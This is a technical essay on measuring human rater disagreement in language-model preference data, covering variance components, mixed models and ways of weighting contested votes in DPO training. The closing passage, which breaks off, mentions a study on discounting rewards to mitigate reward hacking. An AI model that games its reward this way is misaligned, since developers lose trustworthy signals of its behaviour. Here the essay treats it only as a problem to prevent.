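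Percentages from different G studies aren't always comparable. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge the safety of 141 responses and attributed 43.8% of the variance to the choice of judge and 16.7% to the interaction between item and judge. Sunkavalli's percentages describe single scores, while Messing's are shares of the variance in the benchmark's overall average, where averaging has already removed most of the noise in single judgments.

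Messing also tested judges on preferences, using 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with a single human vote. When the judges gave ratings from 1 to 5, averaging three judges and five wordings of the instructions raised agreement with the human vote from 67.0% with one judge to 72.5%. When the judges picked a winner instead, agreement rose from 68.3% to 69.6%.

### Reading the two tables side by side

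A G study of models estimates how far the models' ratings spread. A developer needs a second G study, in which people rate the same items, to estimate how far people's ratings spread. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a methods tutorial, demonstrates both with simulated data, so its numbers are not findings about real models. Three simulated models rate 120 short written requests, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. Three simulated people each rate the same requests once.

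| Source of variance | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the requests | 1.089 | 0.871 |
| General severity of each model or person | 0.077 | 0.145 |
| Interaction with the request | 0.154 | 0.391, including residual |
| Wording of the instructions, with its interactions | 0.186 | Not varied |
| Repeated runs, with residual | 0.108 | Part of the interaction figure |
| Total spread on one request | 0.525 | 0.536 |

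Repeated runs of a single model with one wording agree at about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. A relative coefficient that also counts differences between models and wordings as error is 0.74 for a single run. Five runs raise it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88.

The coefficient also depends on whether the models are treated as fixed. With one run of each combination of the three models and four wordings, it is 0.93 if the models represent capable models in general and 0.98 if the claim covers only these three. Neither figure measures agreement among people.

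The total spread is almost the same for models and people, but more than half of the models' total comes from the wording and repeated runs. Equal totals also wouldn't show that models and people disagree about the same requests, because the models could be divided on one half of the requests and the people on the other.

Kishore also built a bias into the simulation that makes all the models favour longer requests more than the people do. For each standard deviation of extra length, the models' average score rises by 0.23 points relative to the people's. Because the models share this bias, it increases the differences between the requests' scores and makes the models' ratings look more reliable. In real preference data, length was the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified. If every model judge preferred long responses, a G study of the judges could show close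 agreement on the items where people are most often divided.

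## Variance components in real preference data

In a basic G study, every rater scores every item. Preference data rarely fit this design. A prompt can have several items, the answer is often a vote rather than a score, and most raters see only a small part of the dataset. Generalizability theory can handle all of this if the data contain the right overlaps.

### Items within prompts

The necklace prompt could have dozens of items, each with a different pair of responses. Statisticians call items nested within prompts when each item belongs to only one prompt. Nesting splits the item component in two, and the interaction with it:

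rating = mean + prompt + item + rater + rater-by-prompt + rater-by-item + residual

The ends of the rating scale have to mean the same thing on every item. If a 5 means a strong preference for the response shown first, and the developer shuffles the order, the first response can't be systematically better on any prompt, so the prompt component is zero. If a 5 means a strong preference for the longer response, the prompt component measures how much the preference for length varies between prompts, and the rater component measures how much raters differ in their general taste for length. Someone who likes long recipes but short definitions contributes to the rater-by-prompt component. A rater's reaction to one particular pair of responses contributes to the rater-by-item component.

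Researchers can estimate the components by comparing pairs of answers. The covariance of two answers is the average product of their deviations from the overall mean, and it equals the sum of the components they share. The earlier worked example had an item component of 1.0, a rater component of 0.1, an interaction of 0.6 and a residual of 0.5. Suppose the item component splits into 0.3 for prompts and 0.7 for items, and the interaction splits into 0.2 for rater-by-prompt and 0.4 for rater-by-item.

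| Two answers from | Components they share | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| The same rater, same item, different days | All except the residual | 1.7 |
| Different raters, same item | Prompt, item | 1.0 |
| The same rater, different items for one prompt | Prompt, rater, rater-by-prompt | 0.6 |
| Different raters, different items for one prompt | Prompt | 0.3 |
| The same rater, different prompts | Rater | 0.1 |

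Subtraction gives the components. For example, the item component is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the rater-by-prompt component is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

If every prompt has only one item, the data can't provide the two covariances between different items under the same prompt. The data then show that the prompt and item components add up to 1.0, but 0.9 and 0.1 would fit as well as 0.3 and 0.7. The two interactions can't be estimated separately either. More raters or more prompts won't help, because only a second item can show whether people disagree across the prompt or just on one pair of responses. The items for a prompt should also use different responses, since two items that share a response will be related for that reason alone.

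### Subtracting one rating from the other

Where raters score each response separately, as in HelpSteer2, subtracting one score from the other removes part of the disagreement:

| | Response A | Response B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

Rater 2 is two points more severe than Rater 1, but they have the same preference. Rater 3 really does react differently to the two responses, and the subtraction keeps that. In symbols, let a be a response's average quality, b_r rater r's general severity, c the rater's stable reaction to a response and e the momentary noise. Then

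rating of A = μ + a_A + b_r + c_rA + e_rA

A − B = (a_A − a_B) + (c_rA − c_rB) + (e_rA − e_rB)

The severity b_r cancels for the same reason that adding a constant to both scores in the Bradley–Terry model doesn't change the preference probability. This is why pairwise data identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues note. A dislike of the whole topic also cancels, because it lowers both ratings equally. The noise doesn't cancel, so if each rating has independent noise with a variance of 0.5, the noise in the difference has a variance of 1.0.

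A rater's severity cancels completely from the difference between two scores only if the scale extends low enough for that rater to score the responses differently. If a very severe rater gives both responses a 1, the scores show no preference, even if the rater has one. Differences in how much of the scale raters use don't cancel either. Someone who uses the full range will record larger differences than someone who stays between 2 and 4, even if they feel equally strongly.

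### Votes and sparse data

A vote records only which response won, so the model has to work with probabilities. A rater's lean can move a 50% chance a long way, but it can't move a 95% chance up by the same amount. Logistic mixed models therefore add the effects on the log-odds scale:

log [P / (1 − P)] = mean + prompt + item + rater + interactions

Adding 1 to the log-odds moves a probability from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. The left side of the formula is the score gap in a Bradley–Terry model in which the gap can differ from rater to rater. The formula has no residual term because P already accounts for the randomness of the vote.

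*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) fitted a simple version to human choices between short stories. Seven students of English or psychology judged 60 pairs of stories, with no option to call a tie. In each pair, a model trained to reason at length competed with an ordinary model from the same developer. The researchers fitted each matchup separately, with one variance for pairs and one for raters:

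| Matchup (20 pairs each) | Votes for the reasoning model | Pair variance | Rater variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5, automatic effort, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5, high effort, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 0.00 | 0.58 |

A rater variance of 0.58 is a standard deviation of 0.76 in log-odds. If a typical rater chose GPT-5's story 63% of the time, raters one standard deviation above and below would choose it 78% and 44% of the time. The raters also judged five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, which makes 18 analyses in all. The rater variance was larger than the pair variance in 12 of them. The estimates are rough. In six of the 18, the pair variance was estimated as exactly zero, more likely because there were only 20 pairs and seven raters than because all the pairs were alike.

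Ignoring differences between raters would have changed the paper's conclusions. Ten of the 18 preferences differed reliably from 50% when the researchers allowed only for differences between pairs, but only five did when they also allowed for differences between raters.

These models have no prompt or interaction term, and the data within a matchup couldn't have supported either. Each prompt supplied one pair per matchup, so the pair variance combines prompt and item effects. Each rater voted once on each pair, so the data can't separate a lasting reaction to a story from a passing one. In a logistic model, an unmodelled interaction pulls the average probabilities towards one half, as smaller pair and rater effects would.

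Most preference datasets are much sparser than this one, with each rater seeing a small share of the items. Estimating each rater's lean and measuring how far the estimates spread overstates the variation between raters, because error in the estimates adds to the spread. If each rater votes on ten items that are all close to even, the error in a rater's estimated log-odds has a variance of about 0.4. If the true variance between raters is 0.3, the estimates will have a variance of about 0.7. Stanford AIMS Lab corrects for this by subtracting the average squared standard error. A mixed model instead estimates the spread directly, and it shrinks the estimates with the least data most strongly. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) uses a mixed model for a related nested problem, in which language models answer several wordings of each task.

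When every item has its own raters, as in PRISM, no model can make up for the missing overlap. Pairwise comparisons alone also can't identify the distribution of preferences in a mixed population, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary, according to a proof cited in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). A mixed model gets around this by assuming that the raters' effects follow a bell curve and estimating only its width, but two opposed camps of raters would violate that assumption.

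### Repeats and changes over time

The 1.7 in the covariance table comes from repeated answers. Subtracting this from the total variance of 2.2 leaves the residual of 0.5. Repeated answers also make it possible to estimate the interaction in a logistic model, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend them as a test for answers with no opinion behind them.

The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was large enough to estimate a rough overall consistency rate but not separate variance components. Because consistency was low, the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the rater had called one response much better. This makes the test less noisy but leaves out mild preferences.

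Using repeat ratings assumes that a rater's passing moods average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what happens if they don't. Their "rater state shift" is a sustained change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control that comes from working conditions, such as weeks of distressing prompts. They suggest that strained raters might come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional reassurance.

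If a share f of the votes comes from raters in a shifted state, and the shift changes the chance of preferring a response by δ, the average vote moves by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and collecting more votes under the same conditions won't correct it. Votes cast under shared conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent votes. For groups of n raters whose answers correlate at ρ within each group, the standard correction divides the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

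All of these figures are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters. The possibility of a correlation still affects the design of a G study, because if all the raters judge an item in the same bad week, the shift in their ratings will look like a property of the item. If they also repeat their ratings that week, the shift will look stable.

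There is better evidence that differences between raters can be mistaken for changes over time. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analysed reviewers' scores for recordings of interviews by an AI agent. The fortnight in which an interview took place explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. One reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than another, yet flagged fewer critical failures. If the mix of reviewers had changed from one fortnight to the next, the agent would have seemed to improve or decline. The paper recommends sending part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater the same across all batches. A rater's general severity would cancel out when comparing two responses, but a growing preference for reassuring responses would still affect the comparison.

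### One interaction variance for the whole dataset

Even a perfect G study of this kind would not show which prompts divide people, because it averages the interaction variance over the dataset. If the interaction variance is 0.1 on a prompt about the capital of France and 1.1 on the necklace prompt, the G study gives only their average, 0.6.

Zhang and Çöltekin calculate the variance of the ratings on each item separately. That variance also includes raters' general habits and momentary noise, and it is very imprecise with few raters. In the example, adding the rater component of 0.1 and the residual of 0.5 brings the total variance to 0.7 on the capital and 1.7 on the necklace. If ratings follow a bell curve and four people rate one item from each prompt, the capital item will have the larger calculated variance about 24% of the time. With 20 raters, this falls to about 3%.

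With enough data on each prompt, a researcher can also analyse each one separately. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) estimates variance components separately for each outcome in language models' own preferences, which is practical because a researcher can sample a language model as often as needed. With people, it makes more sense to analyse all the prompts together in a model that lets the spread vary between prompts.

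Such a model is called a location-scale mixed model. The location part predicts the average rating, as an ordinary mixed model does. The scale part predicts the spread:

log(variance on prompt p) = γ₀ + γ₁z_p + ω_p

Here γ₀ sets the typical spread, z_p is a known feature of the prompt, such as whether it is underspecified, and γ₁ measures how much that feature affects the spread. The term ω_p is the prompt's departure from what its features predict. The logarithm keeps the variance above zero. The model assumes that the departures are normally distributed and estimates their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is close to zero, one interaction variance is an adequate summary.

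The model shrinks noisy estimates as the beta-binomial model does for votes. Suppose half the prompts have a spread of 0.7 and half have a spread of 1.7. On the log scale, a prompt's estimate would keep only about 17% of its difference from the average with four ratings, and 64% with 20. With four raters per prompt, a location-scale model could show that spreads vary, and perhaps that underspecified prompts have larger ones, but it would provide little information about any one prompt.

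The model also needs graded answers, because the average of a set of binary votes already determines their variance. To tell whether the lasting disagreement or the noise varies between prompts, researchers need repeated answers on many prompts and a separate scale equation for each kind of spread. The results still depend on the assumed form of the model, a problem that *Assessing the impact of variance heterogeneity and misspecification in mixed-effects location-scale models* (2025) examines.

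### Four raters on VariErr

Few datasets of human judgments include enough repetition for an analysis of this kind. One that comes close is VariErr, which contains 500 of the sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. Four raters labelled each pair and explained their labels in writing. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own, without being told who had written it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, fitted logistic mixed models to three different outcomes:

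| Outcome | Item variance | Rater variance | Other components |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.05 between trials |
| A rater later rejects their own label | 0.00 | 1.41 | None |
| A rater accepts a label when checking it | 0.94 | 1.16 for the checker, 0.02 for the author | 0.23 for author–checker pairs |

For the first outcome, the researchers assumed that each item had one true label, the consensus, and counted any other label as an error. These errors depended mostly on the item. Items they classed as ambiguous had nine times the odds of an error, but they identified ambiguity from the raters' own answers, so the two were bound to be related. Features of the text, such as sentence length and shared words, predicted almost nothing.

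The second outcome defines truth separately for each rater, so a label is an error only if the rater who gave it later rejects it. A typical rater rejected about 7% of their own labels. The error rate varied a great deal between raters but hardly at all between items. The odds of an error on ambiguous items were 0.68 times those on other items, as raters tended to stand by their answers to ambiguous items even when others had answered differently.

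The evidence that individual truth describes VariErr better is weaker than Chew and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Under their test for individual truth, the variances for authors and for author–checker pairs should be much larger than the item variance when raters check labels, but they were 0.02 and 0.23, against 0.94 for items. Only the checker variance was larger than the item variance, and that could be simply because some people are stricter than others about everything.

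The author–checker component measures whether one person tends to accept another's labels across all items. It is also not a rater-by-item interaction, which would measure whether a rater sees a particular item in an unusual way. In four of the 16 author–checker pairs, the rater is checking their own work, so a general tendency to agree with oneself would add to this component. The researchers mention other possible causes, such as shared shortcuts and shared training, and say the component is evidence, but not proof, of differing interpretations.

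Four raters are too few for any of these models to estimate how much rater tendencies vary in a wider population, even if the researchers knew each rater's tendency exactly. A variance of 1.41 from four values has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 20. A fifth rater could change the estimate, but 500 more items would hardly narrow the interval. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that few raters and few repeats can leave the components confounded. They recommend more raters in a crossed design, repeated judgments and records of who the raters are.

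### Correcting each rater's scale

PRISM has the opposite strengths, with well over a thousand raters but no item that two of them share. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gets around the missing overlap by using a reward model's score as a stand-in for the quality of each response. The method, whose name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, first fits a straight line for each rater:

rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset

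The offset shows how generous the rater is overall, and the slope shows how much the rater stretches the scale. A line fitted to only a few scores is unreliable, so the method shrinks each rater's slope and offset towards the average for all raters. The weight on a rater's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of the true values between raters and V is the error variance of that rater's estimate.

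Raj tested the method on new scores from 1,394 PRISM raters, each with at least six scores on the 100-point scale:

| Adjustment to the reward model's scores | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the prediction error by 8.58% compared with fitting one line to all raters. The reduction was 5.88% in a stricter test on held-out conversations. The raters' offsets had a standard deviation of about 11 points, so some raters give much higher scores overall than others. Demographic traits explained very little of this variation. The method needs about five scores from a rater before it helps, and it made predictions worse for 28% of raters.

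The correction doesn't change which of two responses a rater is predicted to prefer as long as the rater's slope is positive, because the higher score stays higher. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but the share of pairs in the right order was 68.34% before and after the correction. The offset also cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. Correcting the offsets alone gave a 7.46% reduction, so most of the improvement comes from a kind of disagreement that comparisons already remove.

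Raj reports that the average loss on preference pairs, which depends on the size of the score gap, fell by 5.7%. The median change was close to zero, so the gain came from a minority of pairs. Raj links the gain to raters with unusual offsets, but an offset can't affect the gap between two scores from the same rater, so any real gain must come from the slopes. On MultiPref, where raters compare responses directly, a formula predicted an 18% benefit, but the actual benefit was 0.47%. Raj says this is because MultiPref's five-point answers aren't normally distributed. Another possible reason is that a direct comparison has no general severity to correct.

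The method also failed badly with some underlying language models, in a test where rating scales stood in for individual human raters. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters in the data Raj used, so Raj treated its five rating scales, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. With reward models trained only on coherence, the method reduced the error in predicted coherence by 42% for Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small was inconclusive. When Raj trained the same four models on verbosity instead, the error in coherence fell by 42% to 43% for all of them. On the human ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, the method helped with all three reward models tested, including one based on a small Llama model. The failures are therefore more useful as evidence of the risk of poorly trained reward models than as evidence about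 differences between people.

### A design for the missing study

No published study appears to have estimated rater, item and prompt components, with their interactions, from human choices between pairs of responses. The story comparison comes closest, but it has no prompt or interaction term. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) lets preferences between models vary with a rater's age, ethnicity and politics, but not between individuals in the same group. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) gives each rater separate parameters in a Bradley–Terry model of mental healthcare questions, but does so to guard against overfitting, not to divide the variance. Part of the reason is a lack of data. Pandita and colleagues note that public datasets often omit the identifiers that link a rater's answers.

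A study that filled the gap could be small. It could use 100 prompts, drawn at random from the kind the developer cares about, with six responses to each prompt arranged into three separate items. Each of 100 raters from the target population could judge all the items for 20 prompts, so that every prompt has 20 raters and the study has 6,000 judgments. For 20 randomly chosen prompts, the raters would judge the same items again a few weeks later without seeing their first answers, which adds 1,200 judgments. At 50 cents each, the 7,200 judgments would cost $3,600, and each rater would make 72 of them on average.

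| Feature | What it separates |
|---|---|
| Three items per prompt, with no shared responses | Prompt effects from item effects |
| The same raters on all three items | Reactions to a prompt from reactions to particular responses |
| Raters with different but overlapping sets of prompts | Raters' general habits from properties of the items |
| 20 raters per prompt | Contested prompts from agreed ones |
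| Repeated answers | Lasting disagreement from momentary noise |
| Each prompt spread over several weeks | Properties of a prompt from changes in the raters' shared conditions |

Raters should answer on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, so that the spread of answers can vary separately from their average. The order of the two responses should be randomised and recorded so that the model can estimate any bias towards the first response. Researchers should also record a permanent code for each rater, the time of each answer and what the rater had been working on beforehand. They need to choose in advance what the ends of the scale stand for, such as the longer and the shorter response, so that the prompt component has a meaning. They can analyse the same answers again with a different choice, such as the more and the less cautious response.

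Concentrating the repeats on 20 prompts gives 60 repeated answers on each. A location-scale model could estimate whether the prompts with the widest spread have more lasting disagreement or only noisier answers. For the other 80 prompts, the model would have to rely on the pattern in those 20. Before trusting the result, the researchers should run the same analysis on simulated data in which every prompt has the same spread. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* uses a similar check, because estimates from limited data will vary somewhat even when the true values do not.

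## Turning measured disagreement into training weights

A developer who knows how much people agree on each item can treat the contested ones in at least four ways during training. The developer can drop them, keep the majority label but give it a smaller training weight, use a soft label, or keep every vote. A training weight is a number that scales how strongly one example influences training. The choice affects more than the speed of learning, because it can determine whether a model becomes confident about a divisive item or stays undecided.

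### Four ways to train on a 3–1 vote

Suppose three of four raters prefer response A. In DPO, let u be the gap between the model's implied scores for A and B, so the predicted share of votes for A is σ(u). Training on the majority label with weight w uses the loss

−w log σ(u)

Each small training step raises u in proportion to w(1 − σ(u)), which is positive however large u is. If nothing else affected the gap, it would take about five times as many steps to reach any given size with a weight of 0.19, but it would still grow without limit.

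With a soft label of 0.75, the loss is

−0.75 log σ(u) − 0.25 log σ(−u)

and the push on the gap is 0.75 − σ(u). This is zero at ln 3, the gap of about 1.10 from the background section's 3–1 example, and negative beyond that. For any vote share p, the target gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), as Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive. The table shows how hard each option pushes the gap upwards.

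| Training on a 3–1 vote | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1.10 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority label, full weight | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Majority label, weight 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Soft label of 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Every vote, on average | 0.25 | 0 | −0.20 |

The target gap includes the factor β, so when β is 0.1, a model that reaches the gap makes A 3¹⁰ times (about 59,000 times) as likely relative to B as it was in the reference model. This does not mean the model writes A three times as often as B. A soft label of 0.5 has a target gap of zero, which keeps the two responses at their original relative probability.

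Weights can also change which response a model learns to prefer. Suppose a model can't tell 100 items apart. Raters voted 3–1 for the longer response on 60 of them and 4–0 for the shorter one on the other 40. A model trained on majority labels predicts a 60% preference for the longer response, although only 45% of the votes were for it. If the 3–1 items get a weight of 0.19 and the 4–0 items a weight of 1, the prediction falls to 22%. Qu and colleagues give the general rule that weights add ln(w_A/w_B) to the target gap, where w_A and w_B are the average weights on labels for each side, so the target stays the same only if the two averages are equal.

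### Soft labels or separate votes

Soft labels and separate votes have the same average loss, but training can still turn out differently. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared them on 10,000 images of everyday objects. One method trained on the soft label, and another drew one vote per image at random for each pass through the data. They measured the model's loss against the full set of human votes, where lower is better:

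| Votes available per image | Soft label | One vote drawn per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 |
| All | 0.510 | 0.505 |

With all the votes available, training on majority labels gave a much worse loss of 0.728. Training on separate votes had a small advantage when votes were scarce and no detectable advantage when all were available.

The advantage may not carry over to preference data. These image models were trained for 200 passes through the data, while preference models are often trained for two or three. If a model trains on one vote per pass for two passes, it will get only votes for A on half of the items that split 3–1 in favor of A. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each drawn vote for 50 passes, so that the model trained on about four votes per image, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. With only two or three passes, a soft label is safer than drawing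 votes.

Soft labels have had mixed results on contested text. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found that they brought predictions about sexism in Arabic comments closer to raters' answers on contested comments, but made predictions worse on unanimous ones. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found no significant gain on contested posts about hate speech, where about 70% of predictions still matched the majority. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a model trained on soft labels identified 70.6% of arguments with an implicit premise, the cases on which raters disagree most, compared with 60.8% for a model trained on majority labels. The two models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

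There is also an argument that a language model shouldn't match the votes at all. A reward model should predict that 55% of people prefer A, but a language model has to write one response, and the better choice may still be A. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) demonstrates the problem with 100 possible actions, some common in the data but low in reward. A model trained on soft labels reproduced the data's preference for a common, poor action. The paper's alternative multiplies the gap inside the DPO loss by 2p − 1:

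−log σ((2p − 1)u)

The multiplier is 1 for a 4–0 vote, 0.5 for a 3–1 vote and 0 for a 2–2 vote. Like a weight, it reduces the influence of contested items without giving them a target gap. The method did better than soft labels on summaries and dialogue, but a language model produced the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with human disagreement.

### From votes to a weight

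A simple weight based on agreement is 1 minus the entropy of the votes. It equals 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. With only four votes, the vote share exaggerates agreement, so it makes sense to shrink the share before computing the entropy. If every population share is equally likely beforehand, which is the beta-binomial model with α = 1, the estimate after k of N raters choose A is

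(k + 1)/(N + 2)

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) applied this formula to votes from three to six raters on TikTok comments. For a 4–0 vote, the formula gives 5/6, which has an entropy of 0.65 bits, so the weight falls from 1 to 0.35.

| Vote | Weight from the raw share | Weight after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 2–2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–1 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 4–0 | 1 | 0.35 |
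| 20–0 | 1 | 0.73 |

Multiplying every weight by the same number acts much like changing the learning rate, so the ratios between weights matter most. Shrinkage lowers the ratio between the weights for 4–0 and 3–1 votes only from 5.3 to 4.3. It matters much more when items have different numbers of votes, because without it an item with a single vote gets the same full weight as one with 20 unanimous votes.

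The shrunken weight also mixes disagreement with uncertainty about the population's share. The 0.65 bits for a 4–0 vote measures uncertainty about the next vote, which includes both. Averaging the entropy over all the possible shares gives 0.55 bits, which raises the weight from 0.35 to 0.45. The lower weight suits a developer who wants to avoid relying on thin evidence, and the higher one is a better estimate of how far people agree.

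Neither version removes the noise. A population split 80–20 has a true weight of 0.28, but four raters drawn from it can produce a raw weight of 1, 0.19 or 0. Two equally divisive items can therefore have very different effects on training.

### Weighting by reliable raters

Some votes may deserve more trust than others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) weights items by how much reliable raters agree. The method assumes that each item has one true answer: A is better, B is better, or they tie. It starts with a guess at each answer, estimates how often each rater is right, uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats the last two steps. A rater's reliability is their chance of being right, averaged over the three possible true answers. The method then drops items that it classifies as ties.

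For the remaining items, the researchers ignore individual votes for a tie, weight the other votes by reliability and calculate s, which is 1 minus the entropy. The training weight is

(tanh(s) + 1)/2

where tanh is an S-shaped function that is 0 at 0 and 0.76 at 1. If all raters are equally reliable, this gives 0.88 for a 4–0 vote, 0.59 for a 3–1 vote and 0.50 for a 2–2 vote. The method is therefore much gentler on contested items than 1 minus the entropy alone.

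The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, adding their method to DPO and two related algorithms, SimPO and IPO. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of an older GPT-4 model. Adding the method raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.06 and 11.7 percentage points. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, it raised the win rate in ten of the 12. The largest gains came on HelpSteer2 where SimPO alone had performed very poorly. Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard was 36.9% before any preference training, 6.1% after training with SimPO alone, and 26.1% after training with SimPO and the method.

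The weights themselves contributed little of this improvement. These are the results for Llama 3 with DPO on MultiPref:

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights without reliability estimates | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates without weights | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| Full method | 38.30% | 46.6% |
| Full method, but with 1 − entropy as the weight | 35.54% | Not reported |

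Reliability estimates produced most of the gain, partly by changing which items the model was trained on. The share of items classified as ties, which the researchers drop, rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and to 32% on HelpSteer2. Using 1 minus the entropy as the weight erased the gain. Those weights are smaller overall, so the model may have learned less from the same number of steps. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

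Assuming one true answer causes problems when tastes differ. If most raters like detailed responses, someone who consistently prefers short ones will often disagree with the estimated answer and be scored as unreliable. Suppose this rater has a reliability of 0.4 and the three others each have 0.7. When the others all choose the longer response and this rater chooses the shorter one, weighting by reliability raises the longer response's share from 75% to 84% and s from 0.19 to 0.37. The item then seems less contested because the rater who disagreed often disagrees with the majority.

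Rater reliability can also break a tie. On a MultiPref prompt about keeping food warm, four raters split evenly between the two responses, but the method still chose a winner and trained on it. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated each rating's position in the record as a separate rater, which may combine several people into one.

### Weights inferred from the model

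Most preference datasets have only one vote per item, so some methods use a model's predictions to decide which votes to trust. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, October 2026) trains a model with ordinary DPO and then looks for labels that contradict the model's predictions. A label keeps its full weight of 1 if the model's prediction matches it or only mildly contradicts it. Stronger contradiction lowers the weight. A label with a weight of one half has no influence, and a label with a lower weight trains the model in the opposite direction.

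They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 19,852 comparisons, after reversing some of the labels at random. A reward model compared the results with those of ordinary DPO trained on unaltered labels:

| Share of labels reversed | DPO | Label smoothing | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 55.1% |

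The method still performed well as the errors increased and about matched PLC-DPO, the strongest competing method. Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO even though the researchers supplied the true error rate. Smoothing softens every label equally, so its result isn't evidence against soft labels based on real votes.

Finding the reversed labels probably explains only part of the method's success. The method reduced the weights of only about 30% of those labels, along with 11% to 13% of the unaltered ones. Depending on the error rate, 49% to 74% of the total reduction in weight fell on unaltered labels. The method also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were reversed, with a win rate of 52.8%.

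A single vote isn't enough to tell reliably whether it is an error or honest disagreement. Luo and colleagues prove that if reversed and honest labels are equally common, the best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), even when the true score gap d is known. That error rate is 50% on an evenly split item and 25% on one where people split three to one. Reducing the weight of minority votes on a three-to-one item also makes the model too confident. If the majority prefers A to B, halving the weight of every vote for B raises the target gap in Qu and colleagues' formula from ln 3 to ln 6, so the model predicts 86% support for A instead of 75%.

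Qu and colleagues instead translate each prompt into Chinese and back, then learn weights that lead the model to make the same prediction for both versions. This helped most when they reversed many labels. But a model can be consistently wrong about how people vote, and rewording the prompt won't reveal that.

**Filtering by an ensemble's entropy.** *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, November 2026) generates 20 responses to each prompt and has each reward model in an ensemble choose the best. If the choices vary widely, it requests a preference label from a more trusted source. Otherwise, the ensemble supplies the label.

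The researchers use a separate filter to remove pairs of responses that seem ambiguous in themselves. It averages the entropy of the ensemble members' predictions, which is the aleatoric estimate from the entropy formula, and drops a pair if the average exceeds 0.87 bits (0.6 in the paper's natural-log units). A single prediction exceeds this threshold when its probability is between 0.29 and 0.71.

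On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, *AERO* reached a length-corrected win rate of 15.3% with 31,500 outside labels, while the closest competing method reached 14.2% with 45,300. Most of the advantage came from choosing which prompts to label. Removing the entropy filter made little difference for much of training and slightly lowered the results later.

The outside labels in this experiment came from a reward model that always gives the same answer, so every pair had a definite correct label and there was no human disagreement for the filter to detect. High average entropy meant only that the ensemble had not learned to predict that label. The experiment therefore does not show that the filter would find prompts on which people disagree.

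### Discounting two uncertainties separately

Singha measures the raters' spread and the model's spread separately. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applies them while an agent is choosing what to do, rather than to individual preference labels. Each possible action gets the score

average estimated value / (1 + λ(a × model spread + b × rater spread))

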